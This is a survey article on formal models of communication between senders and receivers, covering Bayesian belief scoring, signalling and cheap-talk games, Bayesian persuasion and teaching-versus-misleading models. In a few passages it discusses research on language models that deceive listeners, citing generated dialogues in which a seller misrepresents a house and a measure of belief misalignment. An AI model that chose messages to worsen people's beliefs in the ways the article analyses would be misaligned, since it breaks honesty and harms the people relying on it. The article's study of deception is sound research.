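# Formal models of informative and deceptive communication by artificial agents

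## What a message does to a listener's beliefs, and how to measure it

Formal models of communication have a sender and a receiver. The sender knows something about the world and chooses a message. The receiver knows less, revises its beliefs in response to the message and may then act on them. Philosophers, economists, biologists and psychologists have built such models since the late 1960s to work out how signals acquire meanings, how a good teacher picks examples, when to trust advice and when one party can mislead another. Computer scientists have since adopted these models because a program that answers questions or negotiates a price is also a sender.

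Much of this literature concerns teaching, advice, signalling and deception. In teaching, as Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths describe it, a person who knows a concept chooses examples for a learner. A teacher with a certain rectangle in mind might mark two opposite corners, which tell the learner far more than two random points. Advice is meant to guide a choice. In *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (2024), a tour guide who knows what mushrooms are worth tells a tourist something about them before the tourist picks one of three. The simplest signalling needs only a shared code, as in the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 example of one lantern in the church tower if the British come by land and two if they come by sea. In one of the dialogues that Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues generated with language models for *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive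 Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025), a seller deceives a buyer by saying that a small house is quite spacious.

These senders all choose a message for its effect on someone else's beliefs. They may all be doing the same kind of thing, in which case changing the sign of one number in a single equation would turn a teacher into a deceiver. *Reasoning in teaching and misleading situations* (Warner, Stoess and Shafto, 2011) studied two of the cases together, and the model in *Truth and Deception* (2026) is abstract enough to cover a manager informing investors, an expert advising a decision-maker and a firm filing with a regulator. Or they may be doing different things that share some mathematics. The answer depends largely on what separates the helpful cases from the harmful ones. It could be the effect on the receiver's beliefs, the effect on its decisions, the sender's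 gain, the sender's intention, or the receiver's model of the sender. This section starts with beliefs because most of the other candidates require some account of them.

### States, messages and receivers

The *state* is the fact that the sender knows and the receiver does not, which in the seller's case is whether the house is large or small. The *prior* is the receiver's probability for each state before the message. Suppose 50 of the 100 houses on the market are large and 50 are small, so the prior is 50% for each state. The seller calls every large house and 25 of the small ones spacious, and admits that the other 25 are small. The *posterior* is the receiver's probability for each state after the message. Under Bayes' rule, it equals the state's prior times the chance of hearing the message in that state, divided by the total chance of hearing the message. The seller calls 75 houses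 spacious, and 50 of them are large, so a buyer who hears "spacious" has a posterior of two thirds for "large".

That calculation used the seller's actual habits, so the buyer was a *strategic receiver*, one that updates its beliefs using a model of how the sender chooses messages. A *literal receiver* takes messages at face value, or nearly so, without considering why the sender chose them. Abdulhai and colleagues model the literal receiver as assuming that any stated fact is true with probability 1 − ε. If ε is 0.1, a literal buyer who hears "spacious" is 90% sure the house is large, whoever the seller is.

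An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, one for each party, in which neither party can gain by changing only its own. In Lewis's game, as *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021) describes it, one action in each state earns a reward and every other action earns nothing. The lantern code is an obvious equilibrium. If land and sea are equally likely and the reward is 1, the code earns the watchman and the militia 1 each every night. If the watchman began to hang one lantern whatever the state, both would average 0.5. The analysis is harder when the two sides have a conflict of interest, meaning that they prefer different actions in the same state.

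### Scoring beliefs

Judging whether a message made beliefs better or worse requires a score. The *Brier score* for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is coded as 1 or 0. A buyer who gave the true answer a probability of 80% scores 0.04, and one who gave it 10% scores 0.81. The *logarithmic score* is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. In base 2, it is measured in bits, and the same two buyers score 0.32 and 3.32 bits. Lower is better on both. The scores differ most at the extreme, where a buyer who gave the true answer no chance scores 1 on the Brier scale and infinity on the logarithmic one.

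Both scores are *proper*, meaning that nobody can expect a better score by reporting a probability other than the one they hold. Someone who is 80% sure expects a Brier score of 0.16 if they report 80% and 0.20 if they report 100%. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, traces interest in such scores to weather forecasting and to the problem of getting honest probabilities from experts.

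*Mutual information* is the average amount by which messages reduce uncertainty about the state, for someone who reads them correctly. Uncertainty about a 50–50 question is 1 bit, and the seller's remarks remove 0.311 bits of it. *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is the extra logarithmic score that a person should expect for holding one set of probabilities when another is right. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two sets agree. The literal buyer assigns a probability of 90% when the correct one is two thirds, which gives a divergence of 0.290 bits.

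### The accuracy identity

Write p for the true probabilities, q for the receiver's posterior, s for the state and m for the message, and let the receiver start from the true base rate p(s). In a single case the message improves the receiver's logarithmic accuracy by

log₂ q(s|m) − log₂ p(s).

The average over all cases is

Σ p(s,m) log₂ ( q(s|m) / p(s) ).

Now multiply the fraction above and below by p(s|m), the posterior that Bayes' rule gives to somebody who knows the sender's real strategy, and split the logarithm in two:

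Σ p(s,m) log₂ ( p(s|m) / p(s) ) − Σ p(m) Σ p(s|m) log₂ ( p(s|m) / q(s|m) ).

The first sum is the mutual information between state and message. The second is the divergence of the receiver's posterior from the correct one, averaged over messages. So:

**expected gain in accuracy = information − expected mismatch.**

Kemp and Bettencourt (2022), in *The Bayesian Origins of Growth Rates in Stochastic Environments*, derive the same equation for the growth of wealth. Their agents receive private signals and bet on events at fair odds in proportion to their beliefs, and their wealth grows at a rate equal to the right-hand side. The result goes back to a 1956 theorem by John Kelly about gamblers with inside tips. Machine learning researchers call the result the Barber–Agakov bound, and *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) gives the gap in that bound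 as the same expected divergence.

Because the mismatch cannot be negative, no receiver can gain more than the information in the messages. *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) proves this limit in the betting setting. A receiver with a correct model of the sender has no mismatch, so it cannot lose accuracy on average, however hostile the sender. A receiver loses accuracy on average only when its model is wrong enough for the mismatch to exceed the information in the messages. The literal buyer's misreading of the seller reduces the buyer's average gain by 0.256 bits, but the buyer still gains 0.056 bits, because a seller who misdescribes only a quarter of the houses is a fairly good source.

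In equilibrium, the receiver forms beliefs by applying Bayes' rule to the sender's actual strategy, so the mismatch is zero for every message the sender uses. The sender can still lie often, but the receiver's beliefs cannot get worse on average.

A message can still make an individual receiver's beliefs less accurate, even if the receiver knows the sender's habits perfectly. When the seller calls one of the 25 small houses spacious, the strategic buyer's probability for the truth drops from a half to a third, a loss of 0.585 bits. Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, uses a case with this structure to show that a fully rational receiver can be deceived in equilibrium. Sobel compares the message with another the sender could have sent, whereas the identity compares with the prior. Rival definitions of deception differ on this and many other points. *Pointwise Partial Information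 Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* (2018) makes the parallel point about Kelly's gambler, whose tips pay on average but not in every race.

Under the logarithmic score, a well-informed buyer cannot lose on average in any one state, such as when the house is small. The gain on the small houses that the seller admits are small always at least offsets the loss on the others. In the earlier example, the mean gain over small houses is 0.208 bits. The buyer can lose on average in one state under the Brier score. For example, suppose 90 of 100 houses are small, and the seller calls all 10 large houses and 40 of the small ones "spacious". The buyer knows this, so hearing "spacious" raises their probability that the house is large from 10% to 20%. Over the small houses, the buyer's average Brier score worsens from 0.010 to 0.018, while the average logarithmic score improves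 by 0.009 bits. Over all the houses, both averages improve.

Under the logarithmic score, messages can lower a receiver's average score only if its model of the sender is wrong. If that model is right but the prior is wrong, the receiver's average gain over its starting score is the mutual information plus the divergence between how often each message comes and how often the receiver expected it. Neither term can be negative.

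### A sender who is right one time in five

In the lantern example, land and sea are equally likely. The watchman has defected and shows the correct number of lanterns on 20% of nights, but the militia assumes he does so on 90%.

The information in his reports is 1 bit, the initial uncertainty, less the 0.722 bits that remain for somebody who knows his record. That leaves 0.278. The mismatch is

0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.1) = −0.434 + 2.400 = 1.966 bits.

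On average, the militia loses 1.688 bits a night (0.278 − 1.966 = −1.688). Counting directly gives the same answer, since the militia gains 0.848 bits on one night in five and loses 2.322 bits on each of the other four. In Kemp and Bettencourt's terms, a gambler who trusted the watchman this much and bet at even odds would have about 31% of the stake left after a typical round.

Now suppose the militia learns of the 20%. The watchman sends the same reports as before, but the militia now reads two lanterns as an 80% chance of an attack by land and gains 0.278 bits a night.

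| Reports that are correct | Information (bits) | Mismatch if the receiver assumes 90% | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.531 | 0.000 | +0.531 |
| 80% | 0.278 | 0.064 | +0.214 |
| 50% | 0.000 | 0.737 | −0.737 |
| 20% | 0.278 | 1.966 | −1.688 |
| 0% | 1.000 | 3.322 | −2.322 |

A trusting receiver breaks even when the sender is right about 73% of the time. A watchman who decides what to report by tossing a coin therefore harms this receiver, even though he doesn't intend to deceive anyone. If the receiver knows that a watchman is always wrong, his reports are as useful as those of one who is always right.

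Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, build on Bröcker's derivation to prove the corresponding identity for any proper score, not just the logarithmic one, with the true base rate as the baseline. Forecasters call the information term "resolution" and the mismatch "reliability". Under the Brier score, the watchman's reports carry (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.09 of information and cause (0.9 − 0.2)² = 0.49 of mismatch, a net change of −0.40. The militia's average score worsens from 0.25, the score for always forecasting 0.5, to 0.65.

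### Hiding, misleading and measuring the damage

A sender can leave a receiver worse informed through either term. A poker player lowers the information by keeping the same face for every hand, and raises the mismatch by acting confident with a bad hand against an opponent who takes confidence as a sign of a good one. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) make this distinction in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*, using simulations of a buyer whose first choice of fruit gives a seller evidence about what to charge later. They measure hiding by the mutual information between the buyer's tastes and its choice, and misleading by the divergence between the behaviour the seller expects and the buyer's real behaviour. This divergence differs slightly from the mismatch above because it compares strategies rather than posteriors, but both are zero when the seller's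 expectations are right. Claude Shannon's original model of a communication channel can hardly represent misleading in this sense, because it assumes, as *Information-theoretic models of deception* notes, that both ends understand the symbols.

If a sender reveals nothing and the receiver knows this, the receiver's beliefs stay at the prior. But a sender who exploits a receiver's wrong model can make those beliefs less accurate than the prior, by as much as the receiver's confidence allows.

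Whether people mean loss of accuracy when they talk about deception is partly an empirical question, and Abdulhai and colleagues have some evidence on it. Their measure, "belief misalignment", is the listener's distance from the truth after a conversation minus the distance before it, divided by the number of statements the possible deceiver made. Twenty people rated 60 dialogues for deceptiveness. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.788, compared with 0.738 for a measure of how far beliefs moved in any direction and 0.609 for a count of false statements. Sixty dialogues are not many, and a language model stood in for the listener's beliefs, so the difference between 0.788 and 0.738 is weak evidence that belief misalignment is the better of those two measures. Its larger advantage over counting false statements is more persuasive.

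The distance in this measure is the absolute difference between belief and truth, which is not a proper score. A buyer with good grounds for being 80% sure should expect a distance of 0.32 if they stay at 80%, but only 0.20 if they become certain. By this measure, a seller who talked buyers into overconfidence about something probably true would be improving their beliefs.

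## Signalling, cheap talk and persuasion, 1969 to 2011

The accuracy identity takes the sender's habits as given. Game theorists try to explain them by working out which strategies form an equilibrium. In the usual model, which Sobel (2007) reviews in *Signaling Games*, chance picks a state s that only the sender sees. The sender then chooses a message m, and the receiver sees m and chooses an action a. The payoffs u_S(s, m, a) and u_R(s, m, a) can depend on all three.

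How much the receiver learns depends largely on how far the sender and receiver want the same actions, how much sending a message reduces the sender's payoff, whether the sender can prove its claims, and whether it must commit to a strategy before learning the state.

### A shared code

David Lewis's game, from the 1969 book *Convention*, has the conditions most favourable to communication, since the watchman and the militia want the same thing and the number of lanterns shown doesn't directly affect their payoffs. The watchman has four possible rules: one lantern for land and two for sea, the reverse, always one, or always two. The militia has four corresponding rules for where to go. Of the 16 pairs, two always send the militia to the right place, and Lewis called these *signalling systems*. Two others always send it to the wrong place. The remaining 12 work half the time if land and sea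 are equally likely.

Six of the 16 pairs are equilibria: the two signalling systems and the four pairs in which the watchman always shows the same lanterns and the militia always goes to the same place. In those four, neither side gains by changing its strategy alone, because the militia would ignore any new signal and the unchanging lanterns give it no information to act on. Economists call an equilibrium with uninformative messages a *babbling equilibrium*. Sobel points out that every game with costless messages has one, even if the two sides' interests coincide. With three states there are also partly informative equilibria, in which one signal covers two of the states, the militia guesses between them, and the code works two thirds of the time.

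A single lantern has no natural link to "land", so the reverse code works just as well. Lewis argued that describing the sender's and receiver's strategies covers everything important about what the signals mean. If he is right, a signal means whatever its use in equilibrium makes it mean, so it can hardly be a lie.

### Costly signals

Job applicants want a high wage whatever their ability, so an employer has no reason to believe those who say they are able. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) showed how education could let an employer identify able applicants, even if it teaches nothing useful. In his example, less able workers produce 1 and able workers produce 2. Getting y units of education costs a less able worker y and an able worker y/2, counting effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else.

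Nobody then has a reason to choose any amount except 0 or y*. Less able workers choose 0 if 1 > 2 − y*, and able workers choose y* if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold for any y* between 1 and 2, and the employer's beliefs turn out to be correct. At y* = 1.5, choosing y* would leave a less able worker with 0.5 and an able worker with 1.25, whereas either would get 1 by choosing 0.

Education can signal ability only if it costs less for workers with more ability. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Under the general version, the *single-crossing condition*, if a low type is indifferent between a less costly signal with a modest reward and a more costly signal with a larger one, every higher type strictly prefers the more costly signal. Biologists have used the same reasoning to explain why strong deer grow extra-large antlers.

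Signals that reveal the truth can still make every worker worse off. If half the workers are able, then without education the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5. With education, the less able get 1 and the able get 2 − y*/2 after the cost of their education, which is below 1.5 for every y* above 1. The employer breaks even in both cases because it pays each worker what it expects them to produce.

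Spence's example has infinitely many such equilibria, one for each y*. Theorists usually select the one that requires the least education, y* = 1, by restricting what the employer may infer from an amount of education that nobody was expected to choose. Sobel finds it unreasonable that this selection ignores how common each type is. If only one worker in a thousand were less able, everyone could earn 1.999 with no education, but in the selected equilibrium the 999 more able workers each spend 0.5 on education to distinguish themselves from the other one.

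### Proof and silence

Some senders can document their claims. In the disclosure games that Grossman and Milgrom introduced separately in 1981, the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. Sobel gives the example of a pianist, who can prove a level of skill by playing at that level but cannot prove that they are unable to play better.

Suppose four sellers own cars of quality 1, 2, 3 and 4, each has a certificate that proves the quality, and buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If no one showed a certificate, every car would sell for 2.5, so the owner of the best car would do better by showing theirs. The remaining three cars have an average quality of 2, so the owner of the car of quality 3 would show theirs too. The last two average 1.5, so the owner of the car of quality 2 would do the same. Buyers can then infer that the seller who shows no certificate has the worst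 car, so they learn the quality of all four cars even though each seller cares only about the price.

This unravelling depends on the buyers knowing that every seller has a certificate. Suppose there are four more sellers, with cars of the same four qualities but no certificates. In equilibrium, the certified owners of cars of quality 3 and 4 show their certificates, those with quality 1 and 2 hide them, and a silent seller gets 13/6, or about 2.17. The owner who hides a certificate for quality 1 gains 1.17 by doing so, yet the buyer's probability for the car's true quality rises from a quarter to a third. The silence therefore tells the buyer more than the prior did, but less than the certificate, which would have raised the probability to 1. The main victim of the silence is the honest owner of an uncertified car of quality 4, since the buyer's probability for that quality falls to a sixth.

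Sobel adds the condition that both sides rank the sender's possible types in the same order from worst to best. Without a shared ranking, silence has no obvious worst interpretation.

### Cheap talk

*Cheap talk* consists of messages that are free to send and prove nothing by themselves. It cannot show employers which of Spence's workers are more productive, because all of them would send whichever message earned the highest wage. It can be informative only if the sender wants different actions in different states.

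Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a sender who meets this condition but is biased. Say that an official advises a treasury on the budget for a project. The right budget s, in millions, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The treasury wants to spend exactly s, and the official wants s + b, where b measures the conflict of interest. Their payoffs from a budget of a are

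u_R = −(s − a)² and u_S = −(s + b − a)².

With b = 0.05, exact figures cannot be credible. If the treasury believed every figure, an official who knew that the project needed 0.40 would say 0.45. If the treasury then subtracted 0.05 from each request, the official would add 0.10. The official can still credibly report a rough category, because moving up a whole category would bring more money than even the official wants.

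Let the categories meet at cut points s₁, s₂ and so on. On hearing a category, the treasury spends its midpoint. At a cut point sₙ the official must be indifferent between the two neighbouring categories, so the official's ideal budget, sₙ + b, must lie exactly halfway between their midpoints. As Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4*, this simplifies to

sₙ₊₁ = 2sₙ − sₙ₋₁ + 4b.

Each category is therefore 4b wider than the one below it, here by 0.2. Three categories fit between 0 and 1, with widths of 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533 and cut points at 0.133 and 0.467. Four would not fit, because the extra widths alone would add up to 1.2. At the first cut point the official's ideal is 0.183, and the budgets on either side of it, 0.067 and 0.300, are each 0.117 away.

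The treasury's expected loss is the average squared error remaining after the message. It is 0.0159 with three categories, 0.0233 with two (divided at 0.4) and 0.0833 with no information. The three-category message carries 1.40 bits. The official's expected loss is always b² = 0.0025 higher than the treasury's, so both sides prefer the most informative equilibrium. Both would do better if the official could be bound to report the exact truth.

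| Bias b | Most categories possible | Treasury's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.0833 |

Crawford and Sobel proved the category structure for a wide class of preferences. Their proof contained errors, which Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected in a *Corrigendum*, but the theorem still holds. Their best-known conclusion is that communication becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

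A naive treasury would do better than a sophisticated one. If it paid whatever the official asked for, the official would ask for 0.05 too much (or for 1, near the top of the range), and the treasury's expected loss would be about 0.0024, less than a sixth of the equilibrium loss. The treasury would in effect be delegating the decision to someone with almost the right preferences, and Wolitzky makes the general point that delegation can achieve outcomes that cheap talk cannot. Nearly every request would be false if taken literally. The treasury would be certain of a wrong number, so its beliefs would do terribly on the logarithmic score, but its budgets would be close to right. The arrangement isn't an equilibrium, because a treasury that understood the official would start subtracting from the requests.

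### Opposed interests

Now suppose the watchman works for the British and gains whenever the militia loses. He reverses the usual code if the militia trusts it, and switches back if the militia learns to read it backwards. The earlier watchman, who was right on 20% of nights, could do damage only while the militia misjudged him.

No code can survive in equilibrium. The militia can always ignore the lanterns and go to the beach, which is right half the time, so in equilibrium it does at least that well. The watchman can always ignore the state and pick lanterns at random, in the same proportions as before. The militia's choice would then be unrelated to the attack and right half the time, so in equilibrium it can do no better than that. The same argument works for any game in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so every equilibrium of such a game gives both sides what they would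 get from babbling.

Wolitzky warns that this does not extend to two sides who merely rank the actions in opposite orders, since the strength of their preferences can still differ. A single-minded sender may also communicate credibly when there is more than one subject. In an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh that Wolitzky retells, a seller has two goods and the buyer will buy at most one. The values of each good and of buying nothing are separate draws, spread evenly from 0 to 1. The seller wants a sale but doesn't care which good the buyer takes. Praise for either good on its own is uninformative, but the seller has no reason to lie about which is better. That comparison raises both the expected value of the recommended good and the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3.

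Unreliable channels can also help communication. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) recount Roger Myerson's example of a sender whose carrier pigeon arrives only half the time. The sender releases the pigeon in only one of two states. If no pigeon comes, the receiver cannot tell whether it got lost or never left, and this doubt makes communication possible where a reliable message would have failed. Blume and colleagues prove that, in the budget model, a small amount of noise improves welfare at almost every level of bias.

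### Persuasion

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) changed the fourth setting. Its sender chooses how to gather information before anyone knows the state, the receiver sees that choice, and the sender must then report the result honestly. In cheap talk, the receiver never observes the sender's strategy and has to infer it. *Information Bargaining* (2025) explains this difference step by step.

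Their example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the correct verdict and considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so the judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge would acquit everyone with no evidence and convict only the 30 guilty defendants with complete evidence.

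The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and clears the other 40. A defendant with an incriminating result is guilty with probability 30/60, which is just high enough for the judge to convict, so the judge convicts all 60. The judge knows that 70 of the 100 defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximise convictions.

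Bayes' rule requires only that the posteriors average to the prior, and here they do, since 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that for any set of posteriors that meets this condition, some investigation will produce it, so the prosecutor can choose among posteriors directly. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 when the judge's probability of guilt μ is below 0.5, and 1 otherwise. The highest expected payoff the prosecutor can achieve at any prior is the height of the lowest concave curve that never falls below the graph of this payoff. That curve is 2μ up to 0.5 and flat afterwards, which gives 0.6 at a prior of 0.3.

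The judge learns from the report, but the verdicts get no more accurate. Uncertainty about guilt falls from 0.881 bits to an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6 bits, a reduction of 0.281 bits, and the judge's expected Brier score improves from 0.21 to 0.15. A judge who acquitted everyone would be right in 70 cases out of 100 and would free 30 guilty people. The informed judge is also right in 70 cases, the 30 guilty people and the 40 whom the investigation cleared, but punishes 30 innocent people.

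Information improves decisions only when it gives the receiver a definite reason to act differently. The prosecutor's report never gives the judge such a reason, because it clears only people the judge would have acquitted anyway and leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting the rest. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent judge convicts. A prosecutor who could not count on this would incriminate 29 innocent people instead of 30, and the judge would be right 71 times.

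A stricter judge gets more information from the report but still makes no better decisions with it. Suppose that convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as freeing a guilty one, so the judge convicts only if the probability of guilt is at least 0.9. The prosecutor's best investigation now incriminates the 30 guilty defendants and about 3.3 of the innocent ones. The judge gains 0.725 bits, more than twice as much as before. If each wrongful conviction counts as nine errors, the judge makes 3.33 × 9 = 30 errors per 100 cases with the report, the same number as by acquitting everyone.

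### One trial under five sets of rules

The table below shows what each setting does in the same courtroom. In the first four rows, the prosecutor knows whether the defendant is guilty. The first and third rows give the most informative equilibrium. The second gives the babbling equilibrium, but no equilibrium under that row's rules produces convictions.

| Prosecutor's situation | Convictions per 100 | Correct verdicts per 100 | Judge's information (bits) |
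|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the correct verdict, talk is free | 30 | 100 | 0.881 |
| Wants convictions, talk is free | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| Wants convictions, an accusation costs 0.5 against the guilty and 1.5 against the innocent | 30 | 100 | 0.881 |
| Wants convictions, can prove guilt or stay silent | 30 | 100 | 0.881 |
| Wants convictions, commits to an investigation beforehand | 60 | 70 | 0.281 |

Commitment therefore leaves the judge better informed than cheap talk does, but less well informed than disclosure of verifiable evidence does. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) derives this pattern from a framework that includes cheap talk, disclosure and Bayesian persuasion as special cases. In that framework, as the sender's power to commit grows, unverifiable messages become more informative and verifiable ones less so. Under full commitment, verifiability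 does not affect how much information the messages convey.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also find that when the sender commits, bringing the two sides' preferences closer together can reduce communication, which complicates Crawford and Sobel's lesson about shared interests.

One objection is that real senders can rarely bind themselves. A prosecutor who privately learned that the investigation had cleared someone would want to report the opposite. Kamenica and Gentzkow reply that law or procedure sometimes binds the sender. American prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, researchers must register clinical trials before enrolling patients, and schools choose grading policies before they know the grades. Where nothing binds the sender, the model still gives an upper limit on the sender's gain, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that a sender gains at least as much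 with commitment as in any of the other games described here.

Recent papers examine when a sender can reach that limit without commitment. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (2025) cites a result by Kamenica and Lin on standard cheap talk with finitely many states and actions. Apart from knife-edge cases, an equilibrium reaches the commitment payoff only if some best plan under commitment leads to a single action in each state. The prosecutor's plan fails this test because, under it, some innocent defendants are convicted and others are not. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), by contrast, shows that when the sender chooses which verifiable results to disclose, the receiver can end up with the same posteriors as under commitment, because the receiver allows for the selection. To deter the sender from deviating, the receiver must respond to silence with the action the sender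 likes least.

### Where deception fits

The unification works mathematically. The same game describes a loyal watchman, an able worker, a biased official and a manipulative prosecutor, and can be used to predict how much each will reveal. However, the definition of equilibrium provides no criterion for calling any of their messages deceptive.

Messages in the basic game have no meaning of their own. If the official and the treasury swapped the words "low" and "high", every budget would stay the same. Blume and colleagues therefore write that the notion of deception has "no content" in their own model. A statement can be false only if it has a literal meaning, which models such as the one in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* have to add.

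The other reason is that, by the accuracy identity, an equilibrium receiver's beliefs cannot become less accurate on average, though they can in single cases. When the investigation incriminates an innocent defendant, the judge's probability for the truth falls from 0.7 to 0.5, a loss of 0.485 bits. The verdict changes from right to wrong, and the prosecutor gains. The prosecutor's report would count as deception under a definition based on single messages and who benefits from them. It would not count under a definition that requires a false statement, because the prosecutor reported the result truthfully, or under one that requires the receiver to misunderstand the sender.

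The official, by contrast, always names the one of three categories that contains the true figure. Each category is narrower than the full range, so every message improves the treasury's logarithmic accuracy compared with the prior. But a message can still lead to a worse decision. If the project needs 0.48, the official says "high" and the treasury spends 0.733, when without advice it would have spent 0.5. In this case the official passes a test based on beliefs but fails one based on decisions, in the same equilibrium.

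## Teaching and misleading in one equation, 2008 to 2019

The biased official and the prosecutor choose messages to influence what the receiver does next. In 2008 the psychologists Patrick Shafto and Noah Goodman modelled a simpler sender, a teacher who cares only about what the learner will believe. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) gives the full version of the model.

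The sender knows the true hypothesis h, which is the state in this setting, and picks some data d to show. For each thing the sender could show, take the probability that the receiver would then give to the truth and raise it to a power α:

P_sender(d | h) ∝ P_receiver(h | d)^α

The receiver applies Bayes' rule, using the sender's habits as the likelihood:

P_receiver(h | d) ∝ P_sender(d | h) × P(h)

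The sign ∝ means that the results still need scaling so that the probabilities add up to 1.

α is the *helpfulness exponent*. If α is 1, the sender chooses an example twice as often when it would give the truth twice the posterior. If α is 0, the sender picks at random among the data that are true of h. As α grows, the sender comes closer to always choosing the best example. Shafto and colleagues kept α at 1 in all their tests. They argue that always choosing the best example works only if the teacher knows exactly how the learner reasons, and that a looser preference for good examples works better when the teacher is wrong about this.

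In 2011, Warner and colleagues allowed α to be negative. At −1, if one example would give the truth twice the posterior probability that another would, the sender chooses it half as often. The two equations are otherwise unchanged, so α alone distinguishes teachers, careless senders and misleaders.

A probability p raised to the power α equals e^(α ln p), where ln p is the receiver's logarithmic score, a measure of how accurate its beliefs are. The sender therefore favours messages that improve this score when α is positive and messages that worsen it when α is negative.

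Each equation needs the result of the other, so Shafto and colleagues solve the pair by *fixed-point iteration*. They start with a sender who picks data at random, work out what a receiver would conclude from that sender's data, then work out what a sender would show that receiver, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. The equations usually have several solutions, and the starting point determines which one the process reaches. Shafto and colleagues assume only that people's choices end up near the solution, not that people go through these steps in their heads.

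### Six boats and three tiles

Warner and colleagues tested the negative exponent with a guessing game. Three tiles in a row show one boat, and any tiles it doesn't fill are water. With S for ship and W for water, the large boat is SSS, the two medium boats are SSW and WSS, and the three small ones are SWW, WSW and WWS. All six are equally likely. The sender sees the boat and covers one tile, and the learner guesses whether ship or water is underneath. The sender cannot lie, because the learner can see the other two tiles.

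Suppose the boat is large. If the sender covers the middle tile, the learner sees S?S, which fits only the large boat. A learner who thinks the sender covers tiles at random then gives the large boat a probability of 1. If the sender covers an end tile, the learner sees SS? or ?SS. Each of these also fits one medium boat, so the learner gives the large boat a probability of 0.5. At α = 1, S?S, SS? and ?SS have weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the sender shows S?S half the time. At α = −1, the weights are 1, 2 and 2, so the sender shows S?S one time in five.

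A learner sees SS? and knows whether a teacher or a misleader chose it. The boat is either SSS or SSW. All three views of a medium boat (SSW) are equally ambiguous at this step, so both kinds of sender show SS? for a third of these boats. A teacher shows SS? for a quarter of the large boats (SSS), so the probability that the hidden tile is ship is 3/7. A misleader shows it for two fifths of them, so the probability is 6/11. The view S?W shifts the probability the other way, because the alternative to the medium boat is a small one, which a teacher would have revealed.

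| Exponent α | Chance of showing S?S for the large boat | Chance of ship behind SS? | Chance of ship behind S?W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| −5 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.26 |

The table gives the first round of reasoning. Further rounds at α = −1 hardly change the last two columns, which settle at 0.55 and 0.43. The results at α = 1 are less intuitive, since the figure for S?W climbs towards 1 but the figure for SS? falls to 0.42 and then drifts back to 0.5. Two of the three views of the boat SWW identify it, so teachers showing that boat gradually stop using S?W. That view comes to mean "medium", teachers of medium boats switch to it, and teachers end up using SS? as often for large boats as for medium ones. The natural inference from SS? ("they would have shown me both ends if it were the large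 one") is therefore strongest for a learner who stops reasoning early.

"Misleading" is a strong word for what happens at α = −1, because the misleader's evidence is true and leaves the learner much better informed than the prior alone would. Identifying one boat out of six takes 2.58 bits. After one round of reasoning, a learner who knows the exponent gets an average of 2.03 bits from a teacher, 1.92 from a sender who covers tiles at random, and 1.83 from a misleader. A learner who mistakes the misleader for a teacher still gets 1.77.

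### Known and unknown intentions

In the first experiment by Warner and colleagues, 64 students played in pairs for 48 rounds. Learners knew their partner's aim and bet up to five points on ship or water. Teaching pairs shared a score, while in misleading pairs the sender scored only when the learner was wrong. In the 29 pairs that remained after exclusions, learners' accuracy was 0.87 with teachers and 0.51 with misleaders.

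When the boat was large, teachers showed both ends 98% of the time and misleaders covered an end 99% of the time. Across all the boats, senders' choices correlated with the model's predictions at 0.93 for teaching and 0.98 for misleading. Numbers that rise and fall together can correlate strongly even when they differ in size, and in the first round the equation gives only 50% and 80% for the two large-boat choices. An exponent of about 6 in either direction would have been closer to the observed rates.

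The exclusion rule is further evidence that nearly all misleading senders misled more strongly than the model predicts. The researchers dropped misleading senders who showed more than four unambiguous views in 48 rounds, on the grounds that they had misunderstood or ignored the instructions. A sender who followed the equation at α = −1 would show about 11. The researchers dropped only one misleading pair for any failure to follow instructions, so nearly all misleading senders showed four or fewer.

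The learners' correlations, 0.98 and 0.93, are weaker evidence, though they look equally good, because half of the 12 possible views have only one possible answer, which anyone who understands the rules will get right. If a literal learner answered 50–50 on the other, ambiguous views, their answers would still correlate at 0.99 with the predictions for α = −1. The useful evidence comes from those ambiguous views, where learners leaned in opposite directions depending on whether their partner was a teacher or a misleader (p < 0.01).

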